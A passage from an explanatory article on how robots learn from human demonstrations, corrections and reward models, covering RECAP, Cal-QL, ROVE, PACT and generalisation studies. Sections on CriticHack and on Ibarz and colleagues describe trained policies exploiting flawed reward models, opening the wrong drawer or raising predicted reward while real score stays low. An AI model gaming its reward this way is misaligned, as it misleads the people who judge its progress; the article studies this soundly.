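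Counting preferences also understates the time people gave. Each session lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 96 comparisons, 48 for each method, would take at most eight minutes. The rest of the session included instructions, a practice round and presumably waiting for the agents to train. Halving the number of labels might therefore save only a few minutes of a session like this, unless people can leave between questions.

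Evidence from real people is also scarce. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies published between 2012 and 2024, and fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors.

### Can a model replace the human judge?

Other teams replace the human judge with a vision-language reward model, which scores an attempt from a recording and the task instruction. Like the memory-card robot's success classifier, this model is an offline human prior if developers train it before the robot practises. But they collect its training data only once and can then use the model on many tasks.

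*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the robot's progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and the researchers compared the scores with labels that people had checked. The best model, the paper's own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and the larger GPT-5 by 0.81, though both date from 2025 and newer models may do better.

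The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot. The test may also make the models look better than they are. Another model had proposed many of the labels, and the researchers discarded every recording where a person disagreed with the label. This could have removed some of the hardest cases.

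They also used the judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with the same starting policy and learning algorithm each time. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (Google) | 10% | 45% |

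The person judged each attempt as it happened, while the models had learned how to judge before the attempts began. The gap probably reflects the quality of the judgements more than their timing, since the more accurate of the two models also produced the better policies. The reward scale also differed, because the person gave only 0 or 1.

Replacing the human judge could save only a little time. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts. At five seconds each, 86 judgements take about seven minutes. On the monkey task, using a model instead saved those minutes but lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points, and someone may still have had to put the monkey back. A model judge would save much more time on a fleet of robots that can reset themselves and practise all night.

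A reward model can also reward the wrong behaviour while success rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from HIL-SERL's) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward model called Robometer to judge its attempts. The success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the simulator's own check for task completion was used instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

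Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the rate fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures made almost no progress and were easy to recognise.

To explain why both outcomes became more common, the *CriticHack* team used a formula for the best policy when training penalises large departures from the starting policy:

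$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here p(x) is how often outcome x occurs, r(x) is the judge's score for it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting behavior. In the experiment, about 17% of the starting policy's attempts succeeded and 14% opened the wrong drawer. If the judge scores both outcomes 0.6 and every other failure 0.1, and β is 0.5, the formula raises success to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, because both score much higher than the other failures. A team that tracked only the success rate would see it nearly double and miss the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

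The problem also appeared on a real arm. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's signal. The team fixed this without human labels by redrawing the images with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scoring them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer counts as progress. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points with little change in wrong-drawer failures.

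The wording of an instruction can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns reward models that score the same attempt differently when someone paraphrases the instruction. Teams that use a model judge therefore still need people to watch some attempts, both high-scoring and low-scoring, because a robot that opens the wrong drawer may score as well as one that succeeds.

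## How are the two combined, and what goes wrong when one follows the other?

Many of the robots described so far had human help both before and during practice. Demonstrations usually come first, because people find it easier to judge or correct an agent that already does roughly the right thing. This order can work very well, but an agent can lose skills when it switches from recorded data to practice, and a live correction can be worse than the behaviour it replaces.

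### Demonstrations first, preferences afterwards

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used a demonstration to get a rough idea of what a person wants and comparisons to work out the details. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward for an attempt is a weighted sum of features φ, such as the arm's speed or its distance from an obstacle. The robot has to learn the weights w. It raises the probability of weights that would give the demonstration a high reward, then updates again after each answer:

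$$P(w \mid \text{demo, answers}) \;\propto\; P(w)\, e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\text{demo})} \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid w)$$

Here β sets how much the robot relies on the demonstration. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two sets of weights, one for a person who wants care and one for a person who wants speed. If the demonstration would earn a reward of 2 under the careful weights and 1 under the fast ones, and β is 1, the probability of the careful weights rises from 50% to 73%. If the person then gives an answer with probability 0.9 under the careful weights and 0.3 under the fast ones, the probability of the careful weights rises to 89%. A clumsy demonstration only shifts the odds, so later answers can outweigh it.

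In numerical experiments, DemPref learned significantly more efficiently than a method that used only comparisons. In a user study, people thought it was better at learning what they wanted than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. Neither result shows the effect of the timing of human input alone, because DemPref had a demonstration that the comparisons-only method lacked, and it chose its questions using its current estimate of the reward rather than showing people the attempts of a practising policy.

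In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had tried the same order with agents that did practise. Their agents first learned from recordings of expert play in nine video games, then practised with a reward model trained on preferences, while the recordings stayed in the replay buffer. Without seeing the game scores, the agents beat an imitation baseline in seven games and exceeded human performance in two. The demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, because an agent that never finds a key can't produce a clip showing its use. In most of the experiments, a program that knew the score answered the comparisons, so people's mistakes had no effect on those results.

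Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from a finished run and trained a new agent on it. In some games, the new agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real score stayed low. The preferences behind the model, collected as feedback during the old agent's training, served as a prior for the new agent, and nobody corrected the model when the new agent found its flaws. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparisons collected only at the start worked poorly.

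### How RECAP works

By 2025, the recorded data could cover many robots and tasks instead of one game. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), a method for improving a VLA through practice, in *π\*0.6* (2025). In its announcement, *π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), the company compares the method to learning to assemble boxes, where someone teaches you the basics, then corrects your mistakes, and then leaves you to practise.

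RECAP works as follows:

1. Train a value function, V(s), on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It predicts how many steps remain until the task is done.
2. Train the VLA on the same demonstrations. Each action comes with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", according to whether it brought the task closer to completion by more than a threshold.
3. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the target task, with every action labelled positive.
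4. Let the robot attempt the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator can take over.
5. Retrain the value function on all the data for that task, then use it to label the new actions. Actions from human corrections are always labelled positive.
6. Retrain the VLA with the new labels. Return to step 4 for another round.

When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label, which asks for the kind of action that beat the threshold.

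The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. After practice, the method calculates an action's advantage by looking N = 50 steps ahead, about one second:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function expects a shirt to take another 3,000 steps, so V is −3,000. If it expects another 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. (The real value function rescales its predictions to between −1 and 0, which doesn't change the idea.)

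The policy then learns by supervised prediction, with the label I as an extra input:

$$L(\theta) = -\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;-\; \alpha \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s, I)$$

$$I = \text{positive if } A(s,a) > \varepsilon, \text{ otherwise negative}$$

In practice, Amin and colleagues omit the label 30% of the time instead of tuning α. The loss resembles that of behaviour cloning, but the robot's failures can stay in the data because the negative label keeps the policy from learning to fail.

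The threshold ε determines what the robot gets better at. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the actions from practice counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% did.

### What practice added, with and without corrections

Amin and colleagues measured *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, which rises if the robot succeeds more often or works faster. The table compares the final policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task.

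| Task | Attempts without intervention | Attempts with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
| Fold diverse laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled after the second round |

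Failures also fell by about half on diverse laundry and espresso. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry, where the researchers tested one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. The espresso robot once worked for 13 hours straight.

The T-shirt task shows that corrections aren't always necessary. Operators gave none, partly because it became hard to improve on the policy as it approached their own speed. But people still gave online feedback by judging several aspects of each attempt's quality, which the researchers combined into one success label. They judged 600 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or as much as 33 hours of robot work. People also had to reset the clothes between attempts.

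Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove one fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says the robot learned this without corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes with corrections for the same test, alongside about 1,000 without. The T-shirt and shorts task is therefore safer evidence for learning without corrections.

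None of the experiments isolates the effect of the corrections, because on all four tasks the gain over the starting policy combines the effects of new practice, outcome labels and any corrections. Isolating it would require training on the same task with and without corrections, using the same amount of robot practice. The larger gains on espresso and diverse laundry don't show how much the corrections helped, since those tasks were also harder and left more room for improvement.

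The contribution of the learning rule is clearer. On T-shirts and shorts, the team used RECAP's data to train PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy. All three methods used the same human labels, so the timing of the human input can't explain the difference.

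### Why an agent can get worse when it starts to practise

In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose to twice its original level only after the second. Amin and colleagues note that this long task needed more data, but they don't identify what caused the fall.

Drops like this are a familiar problem for agents that start with fixed data. One cause is a critic that overestimates actions missing from the data. The policy is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, so it tends to pick these. Suppose the recorded action is worth 0.7 and another action is worth 0.2, but the critic estimates the second at 0.9. When practice begins, the policy tries the second action and does worse than the demonstrator.

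Conservative Q-learning, or CQL (Kumar and colleagues, 2020), deals with this by lowering the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raising those of actions in the recordings. But it can make all the values too low. A recorded action worth 0.7 might get a value of 0.1. If the agent then tries a worse action and learns that it is worth 0.3, that action looks better than the recorded one, and the policy switches to it. The agent may later recover, but it has wasted practice getting worse at something it could already do.

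Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, fixed the scale by giving these penalised values a floor:

1. For each recorded state, calculate the return that actually followed, and use it to estimate a reference value V_ref(s), the average return of the recorded behaviour.
2. Train the critic on the recordings with the usual targets, but add this penalty:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

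3. Train the policy to choose actions with high values.
4. Start practising with the same policy and critic. Draw training batches from both the recordings and the new experience, and continue with the same losses.

D is the set of recordings and α is the strength of the penalty. The first expectation lowers the values of the policy's own actions, as CQL does, but only until they reach V_ref(s). In the example, if the reference value is 0.7, the penalty doesn't push a good action's value down to 0.1, so the policy doesn't abandon that action when it discovers another worth 0.3. ReF-HIL uses a floor during practice for a related reason, to stop its critic from undervaluing what people did.

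*Cal-QL* outperformed the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks. The human prior consisted of recorded data and a reward, and nobody gave live feedback, so the improvement came from the learning rule. But if most of the recordings are failures, the reference values are low and do little to protect the policy.

Even with correct values, a robot can forget what it learned in pretraining. Suppose it can flatten a shirt and fold it, but early in practice it keeps getting stuck while flattening. Nearly all its new data then concerns flattening. Because the same network weights control both skills, updates that improve flattening can make folding worse, and the problem doesn't show until the robot reaches the folding step again.

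In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found that an agent got worse in states it had handled well after pretraining but didn't visit early in fine-tuning. In the game *NetHack*, standard techniques for preserving earlier knowledge helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

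An agent can sometimes preserve its old skills without keeping the recordings in every batch. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) starts practice with a short warm-up, in which the pretrained policy collects some attempts before learning resumes. The agent can then discard the old recordings. The warm-up gives the critic data from states the policy reaches, which keeps the critic's estimates from suddenly failing when learning resumes.

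RECAP is more cautious. It keeps the task's demonstrations in the data, and it restarts each round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Its value function predicts the results of recorded behaviour and doesn't score untried actions, so it avoids the overestimation that *Cal-QL* was designed to control. Throughput on the box task still fell at first, which suggests that avoiding this overestimation doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

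### What if the correction is bad?

RECAP labels every human correction positive, which makes sense only if operators always know what to do and do it well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on practice for the rest.

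Behavior is especially messy when control passes between the robot and a human. In *GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to remove the jerky transitions at the start and end of each human takeover. Their VLA, which also receives a prediction of what will happen next, had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than their own version of RECAP on box packing and espresso making, but they didn't test how much removing the transitions contributed.

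*ROVE* (2026), a June study from XPENG Robotics and three universities, examined what happens when the corrections are often poor, using a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator watched through a virtual-reality headset and matched their body and hands to the robot's pose, and motion capture then transferred their movements to the robot. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back before they started to help. The researchers called this the *adaptation stage*.

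One experiment compared several ways of learning from the same robot attempts and operator takeovers on two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's live corrections, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, the offline prior. It also often hesitated, as the operators had.

ROVE changes how the robot values a takeover. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, as in RECAP, but at the end of the adaptation stage the penalty is 500 points, the same as for a failed attempt. The value function therefore scores everything up to the end of that stage as part of a failure and scores the recovery separately.

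It also leans towards the better outcomes in the data. Ordinary training predicts the average, so if half the attempts from some state finish in 100 steps and half in 300, the predicted value is −200. ROVE gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than its prediction and 0.3 to worse ones:

$$0.7(-100-V) + 0.3(-300-V) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = -160$$

A slow correction now needs a return above −160, instead of −200, to have a positive advantage. The method then labels only the top 30% of actions positive, whether they came from a person or the policy.

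Over three rounds of practice and corrections, ROVE went from 9 to 16 successes in 20 attempts at the whiteboard (45% to 80%) and from 17 to 26 in 30 attempts at the toaster (56.7% to 86.7%). It also had the best average score across the two tasks, ahead of HG-DAgger, RECAP and a method that imitated only high-advantage actions. All the methods used the same robot data, so the difference came mainly from the learning rule. But ROVE's value function had an extra human prior, 180 videos per task of people succeeding and failing at the same job, so its lead over RECAP doesn't come only from how it handled corrections.

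Moving the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the hesitation counted as part of the recovery, lowered the success rate on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%. Both versions looked 50 steps ahead instead of ROVE's usual 16. The drop is only three attempts out of 20, but it fits the idea that the first moments of a takeover are poor examples. More demonstrations also improved the policy trained by imitation alone, although it rarely recovered from failures as ROVE did.

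The policy's actions just before a takeover can mislead the learner too, because HIL-SERL's critic may overvalue a mistake that the operator then rescues. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, also from June 2026, introduced a method called PACT to correct this. From the 20 initial demonstrations, PACT learns to estimate how far the task has progressed. When that estimate falls sharply before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch as suspect. It then compares the critic's values for the operator's first action, a_h, and the action the policy would have taken, a_π:

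$$A_{\text{cf}} = \max\left(0,\; Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_h)\right)$$

If the critic scores the policy's action 0.6 and the operator's 0.4, A_cf is 0.2. PACT subtracts the full 0.2 from the critic's target at the end of the suspect stretch, but only 0.01 at the start, where the evidence against the policy is weaker. It also trains the policy to move towards the operator's action and away from its own.

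PACT averaged 82.5% success across five real-robot tasks, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Both methods had 20 demonstrations and live corrections, so the gain came from how PACT used them, not from their timing or from extra help. On a block-insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the extra policy training and 60% without the critic's correction.

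PACT may lower the critic's values too far, though. In the suspect stretches, HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns that followed, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them. On four of the five tasks, PACT's estimates were further from the returns than HIL-SERL's. But a person had rescued these attempts, so the returns probably overstate what the policy could have achieved alone. PACT's lower estimates may therefore be more accurate for a robot that will work without an operator.

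PACT still assumes that the operator's action is better than the policy's, and it learns this preference from the first step of each takeover. That may be reasonable with an arm and a 3D mouse. On ROVE's humanoid, the first step would often fall in the adaptation stage, so PACT could teach the robot to prefer the operator's hesitation.

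## Which copes better with new objects, places and tasks?

Most of the success rates so far come from robots doing a familiar job in the place where they practised. Generalisation beyond those conditions covers at least three different tests. For the memory-card robot, they could be:

- *A disturbance during a known task.* Someone nudges the motherboard while the arm is pushing the card in.
- *A new object or place.* The robot has to fit a different card into a different board, on a bench with other lighting.
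- *A new instruction or task.* Someone asks the robot to take the card out and put it in a tray.

A robot can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on simulated tabletop tasks it had been fine-tuned for. When they moved the target object by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped the target with another object and kept the instruction the same, the arm often went to the usual spot and took the wrong object. In nine trials they both swapped and shifted the objects, and the arm accurately tracked the wrong one every time. A team that tried only the 10 cm shift would have thought the robot was following its instructions.

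### A disturbance during a known task

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, to put an object on a plate with a simulated arm. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained model. The other had a warm-up on 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO. The simulator gave it a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly.

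Both versions trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions. The table shows how often they succeeded when something changed.

| Type of change | What changed | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Disturbance or unusual start | The object jumped to a new place during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |
| Disturbance or unusual start | The arm started in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
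| Disturbance or unusual start | The object and plate started outside the training area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New object or place | Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New object or place | Unfamiliar receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| New object or place | Unfamiliar table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| New object or place | Strong, changing texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
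| New wording | The same request in different words | 67.2% | 89.1% |

The largest differences came from the disturbance and the unusual arm pose. When the object jumped, the supervised policy lost 63% of its original success rate and the reinforcement learner lost 21%. The supervised arm tended to continue without adjusting, probably because its demonstrations never showed a failed grasp or a moving object. The reinforcement learner had missed many objects during practice and learned to try again. It had also practiced across more of the workspace and with a wider range of gripper angles.

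More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000, and performance levelled off at about 16,000.

This experiment compares learning rules and the states in the training data, but not the timing of human input. The rewards were automatic, and a motion-planning program made the 16,000 demonstrations, so nobody corrected or judged either robot during training. A person who deliberately recorded missed grasps and recoveries might have given the supervised policy some of the same ability before it acted. HIL-SERL's robots have also been shown coping with disturbances, but this doesn't separate the effect of live corrections from that of practice.

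### New objects and rooms

An agent can do well in its training environments but poorly in new ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

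Those agents started with no knowledge of images. A robot with a pretrained vision model seems to need far fewer places. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people record over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, then tested cloned policies in environments and with objects that were absent from training. Testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

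$$1-\text{score} = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

N is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and β and α are fitted to the results, with α negative. If α were −0.5, a team would need four times as many environments to halve the shortfall. Improving an already high score therefore takes many more environments. For placing a computer mouse on its mat, 32 pairs of environment and object gave a score of 0.93. The fitted law predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

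Recording more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 16 environments and 64 objects, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the team had over 6,400. They therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with a different object in each and about 50 demonstrations per place.

With 32 places, this recipe gave success rates of 85% to 92.5% on four tasks, including pouring water and unplugging a charger, in eight unfamiliar environments with unfamiliar objects. In one afternoon, four people collected all the data for the two tasks used to check the recipe. However, the success rate on the water task varied widely between environments, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

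The people who recorded the demonstrations supplied only part of the prior. The robot needed both their examples from many places and general knowledge of images, which came from a pretrained vision model. On the water task, a policy with the pretrained model scored 0.90, while the same network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations scored 0.03. When the pretrained model was frozen, so that training on the demonstrations couldn't adjust it, the policy scored 0.00.

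*π0.5* (2025) extended this approach from single tasks to household chores. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in around 100 homes, as well as recordings from other robots, laboratory tasks, and images and text from the web. In three real homes that were not in the data, the robots put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. Many of these jobs took two to five minutes.

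The Physical Intelligence team also varied the number of locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of different training examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. Both versions did much worse without the data from other robots and the web, so training on data from the test homes did not make up for the lack of a broad prior.

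The useful kind of variety in the training data depended on what was new to the robot. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household chores, but made the robot significantly worse at following requests to pick up objects from unfamiliar categories. Captioned photographs may help a robot recognise a pineapple it has never handled, but they won't teach it how to move around a cramped kitchen.

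All the human input in these robot studies was an offline prior, and practice doesn't automatically extend it to new conditions. On an unfamiliar table surface, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learner fell by 10% and that of the supervised policy by 8%, so practice gave no extra protection against this change. They suspect that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes that the designer didn't include in training. If so, the choice of training surfaces, a form of domain randomisation, matters more than the learning rule.

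With unfamiliar objects, however, the reinforcement learner kept 76% of its original success rate, while the supervised policy kept 58%. The reinforcement learner may have learned through practice to grasp in a way that depended less on the type of object.

A small test on a real arm points in the same direction. *VLaRL* (2026) adds a residual correction, learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, to a frozen VLA. With objects not used to train the correction, the arm's successes rose from 16 to 23 in 40 attempts at pushing a block, and from 22 to 25 in 40 at stacking cups. Gains this small could be due to chance, but the test showed no sign that the correction damaged the VLA's ability to handle new objects.

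### Do live corrections help in a new place?

In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested real robots with new objects, backgrounds and lighting after practice in which people could intervene. They trained π0.5 with either Evo-RL, an existing reinforcement learning method, or ExToken, their extension of it. ExToken sorts the demonstrations into groups of similar movements, then assigns the policy a group to follow in each practice attempt, so that the attempts vary more. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 20 attempts.

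| Task and condition | π0.5 | Evo-RL | ExToken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold clothes, as trained | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| New clothes | 65% | 70% | 90% |
| New background | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| New lighting | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Wipe a table, as trained | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| New objects | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| New background | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| New lighting | 60% | 85% | 90% |

On the wiping task, the gain from Evo-RL carried over fully to the new conditions. On the folding task, Evo-RL added 15 percentage points under the training conditions but only 5 with new clothes, which is one extra success in 20 attempts. Evo-RL adds practice, a reward, live corrections and more human work to π0.5, so none of these gains can be credited to the timing of human help.

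ExToken's lead over Evo-RL is easier to explain. Both used human interventions and the same small number of practice attempts, so the likely cause is ExToken's more varied practice. In a separate simulation, Kong and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts per update, discarded the half that were most alike, and matched the results of training on all of them. That test measured performance on the training tasks, but the new-clothes result suggests that variety also helps when the object changes.

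No study seems to have made a matched comparison of human help before and during training on new objects, places or tasks. However, there is good reason to expect limited generalisation from corrections. If an operator corrects the memory-card robot 50 times at one bench, the recordings contain 50 recoveries, all with the same board in the same light. They may teach the arm to straighten a tilted card, and that skill could carry over to another board if the arm recognises the tilt. But the recordings don't show what the other board looks like.

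The usual way of collecting corrections narrows this further, because the policy has to reach a state before anyone can correct it there. In *ALOE* (2026), for instance, if a VLA fails or runs out of time, a person puts the objects back where the failure happened and demonstrates how to finish.

One remedy is to let the policy practise in more places. *SOP* (2026) connects a fleet of robots to a single learner, which trains on all their attempts and corrections and sends back an updated policy, typically within seconds to tens of seconds. If the robots work in 20 different shops, a correction in one shop can help the robots in the other 19, and the data have the variety that Lin and colleagues found useful in demonstrations. With all 20 robots in one laboratory, the team still gets more corrections sooner but gains little variety.

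*HIL-UMI* (2026) does not need a robot to be present. A person does the task with a hand-held gripper while the current policy runs alongside, and the system keeps the parts of the recording that are unfamiliar to the policy. The person could take the gripper into a new kitchen and record there. The method still counts as online human feedback, because the parts the system keeps depend on the current policy. But the states come from the person's movements, as in an ordinary demonstration.

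A reward model can sometimes apply human judgement to more new situations than corrections can. When a robot is inserting a card into a board, a correction such as "move 2 mm left" helps only in certain positions, but the goal of seating the card fully in the slot is the same on any board. If the reward model recognises a seated card on a new board, the robot can practise there without a person and find movements that nobody demonstrated.

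This requires three things. The robot must be able to practise in the new place, because a reward model can't improve a policy that has stopped learning. The robot must also succeed occasionally, or get credit for partial progress. Finally, the model's judgements must still be right, and they may not be. In *RoboReward*'s tests, the same model could be much less accurate on one set of robot recordings than on another. A classifier trained only on pictures of one motherboard could be even less reliable on a different one. If it counts a half-seated card as a success on the new board, the robot will learn to leave cards half seated.

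### New instructions and new tasks

Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learner succeeded 89.1% of the time with newly worded instructions. But "place the carrot on the plate" requires the same movement as "put the carrot on the plate", so a robot can pass this test without being able to follow instructions that need a different movement.

Chen and colleagues separated changes that left the right action the same, such as a new phrasing or colour, from changes that required a different action, such as swapped positions or a different goal. The two VLAs they tested, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, did worse on every change that required a different action than on any that didn't. Their success rates on the swapped positions and different goals were at least 42 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

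In 381 targeted tests of π0.5, the robot did something familiar in 69%, usually the original task or another task from training. For example, when asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it put a bowl there, as it had in training. It did what the changed situation required, or nearly so, in 27% of tests, and moved incoherently in only 4%.

The training data permit this shortcut. If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the cabinet" shows roughly the same movement, a policy can fit the data by using the instruction to select that movement and the camera to adjust it, without using the scene to determine which movement the instruction calls for. In a test with between a quarter and all of the original demonstrations, success on the changes requiring new actions stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. Practice in the same scenes wouldn't necessarily help either, because the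 shortcut earns the reward there.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes, and training on the matching pairs together. In simulation, π0.5's average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. Each version tested on the real arm had 400 demonstrations, all recorded before training, so the gain came from what the demonstrations covered and how the policy learned from them. The tests used new arrangements of known tasks, so they don't show that the robot could do a task it had never seen.

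The variety also has to be visible to the robot. In one early attempt, the team mirrored the simulated scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy couldn't distinguish the two versions. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Words can carry more information about a new task than a score or a single correction. Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this in four simulated environments, including household tasks and a robot arm. They let a deliberately flawed agent act. At each step, a program compared the agent's action with an expert program's and produced two comments, one judging the last action ("You have gone to the wrong direction") and one recommending the next. GPT-4 reworded the comments in various ways, and new agents learned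 from the recorded attempts and comments.

On tasks seen in training, average performance rose from 38% without language to 58% with both kinds of comment in varied wordings. The researchers then gave the agents 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unseen task, and those whose earlier training included both kinds of comment adapted fastest. In a game about delivering a message, they earned an average reward of 0.61 after 20 examples, compared with 0.27 for agents whose earlier training had no language. Both groups received the same kinds of comment in the 20 examples and during the test, so the difference comes from the language in their earlier training.

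That earlier language is an offline prior, even though it reads like feedback. No person took part, and the comments were about recorded attempts, so they didn't depend on what the new agent did. The agents also kept receiving advice during the test from a GPT model, based on what the expert program would do. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent uses advice on a new task, not whether it can do the task alone.

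By 2026, people could give such advice to a real robot as it worked. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on data from many robots, including failures, and labelled each attempt with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. From this prior alone, the model could fold a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, and it did so as well as expert operators controlling that robot for the first time.

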